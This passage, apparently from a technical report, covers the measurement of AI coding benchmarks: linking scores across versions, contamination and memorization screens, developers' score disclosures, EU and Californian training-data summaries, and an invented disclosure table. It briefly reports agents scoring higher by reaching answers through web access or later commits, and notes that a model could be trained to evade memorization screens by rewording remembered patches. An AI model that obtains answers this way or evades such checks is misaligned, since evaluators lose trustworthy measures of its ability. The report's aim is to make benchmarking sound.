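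Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one. A reader who compared its old score with a new model's 45.5% on the new version might think the new model was worse, when the two could be equally good. Adding 9.1 points to every score on the new version wouldn't make the results comparable, because models don't all lose the same amount. Kimi K3's 17.7% would become 26.8%, far below the 44.2% it scored on the old version.

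Two reference models work better than one. A straight line through the scores of Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 rises about 2.7 points on version 2.0 for each point on version 1.1. The line predicts the new scores of five of the other six models to within 2.5 points, but it predicts about 33% for SWE-2, which scored 23.9%. SWE-2 may be weaker on large changes or better suited to the old tasks, or chance may have played a part. Using SWE-2 as one of the two reference models would have produced a different line.

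The line also fails outside the range of scores used to fit it. It would convert 37% on version 1.1 to a negative score on version 2.0. Testers therefore need several reference models, including some near each end of the range, and should report the line's error on models they didn't use to fit it.

### The limits of a single difficulty scale

A common difficulty scale avoids impossible scores. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each AI model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *b*. If *p* is the chance that the model solves the task, then

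ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *b*

A model solves half the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability, and about 27% of those one unit harder. The units are called logits.

Putting two versions on the same scale still requires shared tasks or shared models. The formula contains only the difference between *θ* and *b*, so without this overlap, adding one unit to the difficulty of every new task and to the ability of every new model would not change the scores.

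FrontierCode doesn't fit a simple shift in difficulty either. If version 2.0 were harder by a fixed amount, all models' scores would fall by roughly the same number of logits, but Opus 5.5's fell by 0.36 and Kimi K3's by 1.30. This is a rough check, because FrontierCode's scores are weighted averages and not pass rates, but it suggests that the new tasks separate strong and weak models more sharply. More complicated scales allow for this by giving each task a second number for how sharply it separates models, though estimating that number takes more data.

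In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single ability score is enough to describe a model's performance across difficulty levels. They used 66 models and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems that people had already labelled easy, medium or hard, and estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone. Models released since September 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared, did better on the hard problems than these estimates predicted. The difference was about 0.40 logits under the most cautious assumption, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%.

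If the same is true of a new benchmark version with harder tasks, a link based on older models would underestimate newer models' scores by several points, and readers could mistake this error for progress. Meng and colleagues also show that a single rising ability explains most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks in another dataset. A single scale is therefore a reasonable approximation, as long as testers don't rely on it for differences of a few points.

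The researchers chose LiveCodeBench because it has no agent harness. On agent benchmarks, newer models usually run with newer harnesses, so nobody can tell whether the model or the harness caused an improvement. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Verified varied by 29.8 points across nine harnesses, and that the ranking of some harnesses changed with the model. A reference agent therefore needs a fixed harness as well as a fixed model.

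### Repairing, replacing and retiring

A benchmark is worth repairing when strong models fail because the tasks are flawed and the rest of the set still measures something useful. For the revised SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. Dan and colleagues clarified instructions but did not loosen tests to match them, since that would change what the benchmark measures. Aggarwal and Hu's forced loosening supports this caution. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or fix, then had to solve each repaired task from its new instructions. The revision dropped 89 tasks, most of them because fixing them would have required changing the tests or their environment.

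The repair also showed that the best models had little room left to improve. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the revised set, and the four best systems scored too close together to rank on a subset of 51 hard tasks. Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2% on the full set and 52.9% on the hard one. The benchmark can therefore still distinguish weaker and cheaper models, and developers can use it to check that an update hasn't broken their agent.

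Removing tasks that every model solves doesn't help with ranking. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top 30 agents on only the 209 tasks on which the top 20 agents' results differed, the spread between first and last grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. There were still no distinguishable neighbouring pairs, because tasks with the same result for both agents had never affected the comparison.

In some fields, changing what the score measures can separate models that would otherwise tie. On ALE-Bench, the top ten models tie when a program only has to beat the median human contestant, but they fall into three groups when the score also reflects how good each program is. This requires tasks with a measurable quantity, such as running time. Dong and colleagues found such a quantity in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and in none of the 30 tasks they sampled from Verified.

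| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Strong agents' patches fit the instructions but fail the tests | Repair the instructions, or drop the task if the tests are at fault |
| Scores exceed the noise ceiling | Test for recall and leakage, and check the audit |
| Neighbouring scores differ by less than their error | Report groups of tied models instead of ranks |
| The models under comparison solve nearly every sound task | Replace the benchmark for those models and keep it for weaker ones |
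| Models reproduce patches or hidden requirements for many tasks | Retire it as a measure of skill |

By these signs, SWE-bench Verified should no longer be used to rank leading models. Epoch AI still runs it but labels it "Flawed", which is reasonable for tracking older or weaker models. The revised Pro is more useful for models below the top, as long as readers remember that its tasks may be in the training data.

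Before retiring a benchmark, its owner should run several models of different strengths on both the old version and the replacement, using the same harness, and save their patches. Companies withdraw old models, and once these models are gone, nobody can use them to link scores on the two versions.

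## What a published score should disclose

A reader needs more than a percentage to choose a safe date, look for leaked answers or link two versions of a benchmark. Only the developer knows what was in the training data, and only the tester knows which tasks ran and what the agent could access. Developers publish some of this information, but rarely all of it for the same score.

### What developers publish now

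Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is thorough about some benchmarks. For the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic names the harness and the effort setting, reports 10 or 15 attempts per task, and gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. For CursorBench, it warns readers not to compare the scores with those in earlier cards, which used older versions. In ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled form, it says it left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program failed too many of the tests.

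The section on SWE-bench Pro gives much less detail. Anthropic reports 81.2% for Fable 5.1, averaged over five attempts, but doesn't name the harness there or state whether the agent could reach the web or later commits. Sealing the environment had lowered the score of an earlier model, Opus 4.8, by 14 points on this benchmark. The benchmark version matters even more. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5 at 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, while the same model scored 99.4% on the revised set.

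Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools on 49 mathematics problems from preprints posted in June 2026, the month of the model's stated cutoff. Anthropic warns that the training data may include some of these preprints and says it has not checked. Outsiders can't search that data, and looking for 49 abstracts would be a small job for Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) has useful notes beneath its score tables. OpenAI gives the effort setting, dates its version of one tool-use benchmark, and warns that its research environment may produce output that differs slightly from ChatGPT's. It also leaves other companies' scores out of a customer-service comparison because those companies had adjusted the prompts.

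Google DeepMind's cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash is harder to use because the company doesn't name the domains where the model's knowledge stops much earlier.

### Two notes about memorization

OpenAI's April 2026 table lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3%. OpenAI put an asterisk beside the benchmark's name and noted that labs had seen evidence of memorization. The blogger ddxgz points out in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* that OpenAI didn't disclose whether GPT-5.5 itself showed signs of it. The note is a reason to distrust every score in the row, but readers can't use it to adjust any of them.

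When Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, it noted that its memorization screens had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. It stated that without those problems, the model's "margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds". As ddxgz points out, the announcement did not identify the flagged problems or give the score without them.

Hugo Bowne-Anderson's *SWE-bench* notes summarize a better-documented screen, which Anthropic used for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model read each patch and estimated the probability that it came from memory. Copied code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, while code that any competent programmer might write did not. If the screen flagged a problem for any of the compared models, Anthropic removed that problem from all their scores.

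A screen for memorized solutions, applied at a threshold of 0.7, removed 8–15% of the problems and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. That lead had been 24.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, so the kind of memorization the screen detects explains little of it. But the screen checks for resemblance to the original patch, so it can miss a fix that the model memorized and reworded.

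These figures also give an idea of what Anthropic's note on Opus 4.7 leaves open. Suppose the screen flagged 8–15% of SWE-bench Pro for that model too, and that the model had solved every flagged problem. Its score on the rest would be between

(64.3 − 15)/85 = 58.0% and (64.3 − 8)/92 = 61.2%

At the lower figure, Opus 4.7 would no longer beat GPT-5.5's published 58.6%. This is an extreme case, and removing the same problems would probably lower GPT-5.5's score too. Still, a buyer choosing between the two models can't work out the corrected gap, because Anthropic's assurance covers only the comparison with its own older model.

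### From overlap statistics to audit trails

Train-test overlap is the extent to which a model's training data contains the test data. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined the main models of 30 developers. A developer passed if it had released its training data, or had published overlap figures for its reported benchmarks and explained how it calculated them.

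Nine of the 30 developers passed. Four had open training data, and the other five, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 3.1, had published an analysis or filtered the test data out beforehand. Google failed with Gemini 1.5 Pro because it gave too little detail about its method, and Anthropic failed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it had published no analysis.

Zhang and colleagues compare overlap figures to the confidence intervals that statisticians report. They would let each developer choose its own method for measuring overlap and report it only for benchmarks on which it publishes results. To show the harm of not disclosing overlap, they cite GPT-4. OpenAI had claimed that the model's results on Codeforces contest problems were uncontaminated, but outsiders later found that it solved all ten pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the recent ones.

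An overlap figure also needs careful reading. The usual method looks for runs of words or characters that appear in both the test and the training data, so it misses translations and paraphrases and counts harmless matches. In one public dataset, Zhang and colleagues found a match with HumanEval that was only part of the definition of a prime number. A match with the contest benchmark APPS was a stock sentence about the first line of input. Neither match would help a model solve the problem.

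The researchers also tried to get developers to use the same benchmarks and search programs, so that readers could compare the results. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers had no incentive to join.

Since then, Anthropic has started publishing some analysis, though not consistently. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on decontamination, the removal of benchmark material from training data, and in 2026 it screened the answers of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Its September 2026 card has no section on decontamination. Screening answers is a different test from the one Zhang and colleagues wanted. It detects memorization that shows in a patch, while an overlap search finds tasks that were in the training data, whether or not the model remembers them.

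Ganhotra's audit-trail rule of November 2026 requires more than either test. Besides the leakage checks and the requirements hidden in the tests, he wants every score to be published with its uncertainty, a list of the tasks reviewers removed, and a second score for the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one. The second score is the most useful addition. If Anthropic had published one for Opus 4.7, the rough calculation above would be unnecessary.

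Parts of such a record already exist. When Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp scores, it listed the old scores, the new scores and the rescoring method in the card's changelog.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content using an official template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before the requirement took effect. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

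According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training from pretraining to post-training. The template's most useful entry for benchmark testers is the latest date on which the developer collected training data. Ordinary cutoff dates often don't make clear whether they cover post-training, so testers may have to use the release date instead.

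A model's training data can include material collected long after its stated knowledge cutoff. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the latest collection date as 6 August, 98 days later. On a benchmark that gains 50 tasks a month, a tester who relied on the April date would treat as new about 160 tasks that might not be. OpenAI's web crawling ended around May, so the later data may have come from other sources, such as examples written by hired professionals, and may contain no GitHub fixes. Testers can't tell from the summary, so the safe choice is to count only tasks dated 7 August or later as new.

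That is still almost four weeks before the model's release on 3 September. However, OpenAI states that the summary also applies to later releases of the model, so a tester has to check for a newer summary before using its date for an updated model.

Knowing when crawling ended is of almost no use to someone testing Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports crawling until July 2026, and the model went on the EU market on 23 July.

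The summaries help much less in finding out whether a model saw a particular task. OpenAI names just one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't mention removing benchmarks. Anthropic adds that it used specialized datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face but doesn't name them. An outsider who found a Django patch in Common Crawl still wouldn't know whether either company's filters had kept that page. The European Commission doesn't require developers to list individual works, and its AI Office won't check whether a model used a specific one.

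Compliance is also patchy. In March 2026, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. By 7 August, AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It also reports that the AI Office is investigating.

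The group grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

DeepSeek-V4's weights can be downloaded, but it has the lowest grades of the five, so access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee more information about its training data. The grades don't measure how much a summary helps with contamination, though. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the law's purpose as transparency and the exercise of rights, especially over copyright and personal data.

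Developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises them to ensure it is complete and consistent with their public summary. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a form for this documentation, but developers don't have to publish the form, which is for regulators and companies that build on the model.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the data collection period and the dates when the developer first used the datasets. Like the EU template, the summary can help a tester choose a safe date, but it doesn't let outsiders search the training data for benchmark tasks.

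### Secrecy, cost and gaming

Developers object to disclosure mainly because they consider their choice of training data a trade secret. The Commission partly accepts this. Its template requires less detail about licensed and private datasets than about public ones, and it doesn't require the exact mix. Open Future (2024), a policy group, argues that trade secrets shouldn't be a blanket excuse when there are legitimate reasons for disclosure, and that benchmarking and auditing, among other things, depend on open information about data.

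Developers have some reason not to publish their training data, since competitors could learn about their suppliers and filters. They have very little reason to withhold overlap figures. If a developer reports that 90 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 patches were in its training data, competitors learn almost nothing about its suppliers or filters.

Cost is a more serious problem for thorough searches like the one by Riddell and colleagues, but searching for exact passages is much cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic already compare texts across huge collections to remove duplicates from at least some of their training data, and a developer could include the few benchmarks it plans to report in that comparison. Finding paraphrases would cost more, so a developer could limit that search to a random sample of tasks.

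Some disclosures could also help people game a benchmark. A list of the tasks with the weakest tests would show developers where incomplete solutions pass, and a detailed description of a memorization screen could help them train a model to evade the screen by rewording remembered patches. Publishing hidden requirements is less risky if the benchmark's owner adds them to the instructions, since every model then gets the same information. Overlap counts, dates and harness settings give little advantage.

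An outside auditor could handle the sensitive parts by supplying a search program for the developer to run on its own machines and publishing only the number of matches for each benchmark. To check that the search covers the right data, the auditor could also search for famous old fixes and newly written ones, as in a recall test.

Auditing keeps the data confidential, but the public has to trust the auditor, and the auditor has to know that it has seen all of it. Zhang and colleagues warn that developers may not keep good records of what went into each stage of training. An auditor who searches only the pretraining data could miss a benchmark that was added during reinforcement learning. Auditing is the best option for confidential details, but developers can safely publish dates, task counts and corrected scores, so an audit is no reason to withhold them.

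### A disclosure statement for one score

The statement below covers an invented model, Heron 3, tested on FixSet, an invented set of 400 software repairs. The right-hand column gives a check that each line makes possible later.

| Line | Disclosure | Later check |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 280 of 392 tasks (71.4%); one run per task; standard error 2.3 points | Judge whether a rerun differs by more than chance |
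| Model | Heron 3, snapshot of 12 October 2026, high reasoning effort | Rerun the same model at the same setting |
| Training data | Latest date for all stages, including post-training: 31 August 2026 | Choose unseen tasks, and test for knowledge of later fixes |
| Benchmark | FixSet 2.1, with checksums for tasks and tests | Detect changes to the tasks or grader |
| Excluded tasks | 8 of 400, listed by name, because the gold patch failed | Count them as failures: 280/400 = 70.0% |
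| Score by date | Answer public by 31 August: 222/300 (74.0%); later: 58/92 (63.0%) | Compare the drop with a control model's |
| Filtering | Developer removed files with FixSet's canary string, but not the original projects | Ask the model to complete the string |
| Overlap | 84 gold patches found in training data by a published matching rule; 70 of those tasks solved | Repeat the search through an auditor, and estimate inflation |
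| Memorization screen | 27 tasks flagged, 24 of them solved; score without them 256/365 (70.1%) | Remove the same tasks from other models' scores |
| Harness | Version, prompts and 200-step limit published | Measure how much another harness changes the score |
| Environment | Network closed except to the model; later commits removed | Rebuild the container and look for remaining answers |
| Leakage review | All transcripts checked; two leaks confirmed, repaired and rerun | Have an auditor examine a random sample |
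| Task audit | Engineers judged 7 of 100 randomly chosen tasks faulty | Compare the score with a noise ceiling of about 93% |
| Records | Patches and transcripts stored with an auditor until December 2028 | Regrade old answers after a repair to the tests |

With the overlap line, a reader can finally put numbers into the inflation formula. Heron 3 solved 70 of the 84 tasks whose patches were in its training data (83.3%) and 210 of the other 308 (68.2%). If the two groups are equally hard, inflation is

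(84/392) × (83.3 − 68.2) ≈ 3.2 points

The task dates are a reason to doubt that estimate. The model solved 152 of the 216 tasks (70.4%) that dated from before September and had no match in the training data, but only 63.0% of the newer tasks. The search may have missed paraphrased fixes, or the newer tasks may be harder. The gap of about 7 points could also be chance, since its standard error is about 6. Running a control model on the same 308 tasks would show whether the newer ones are harder.
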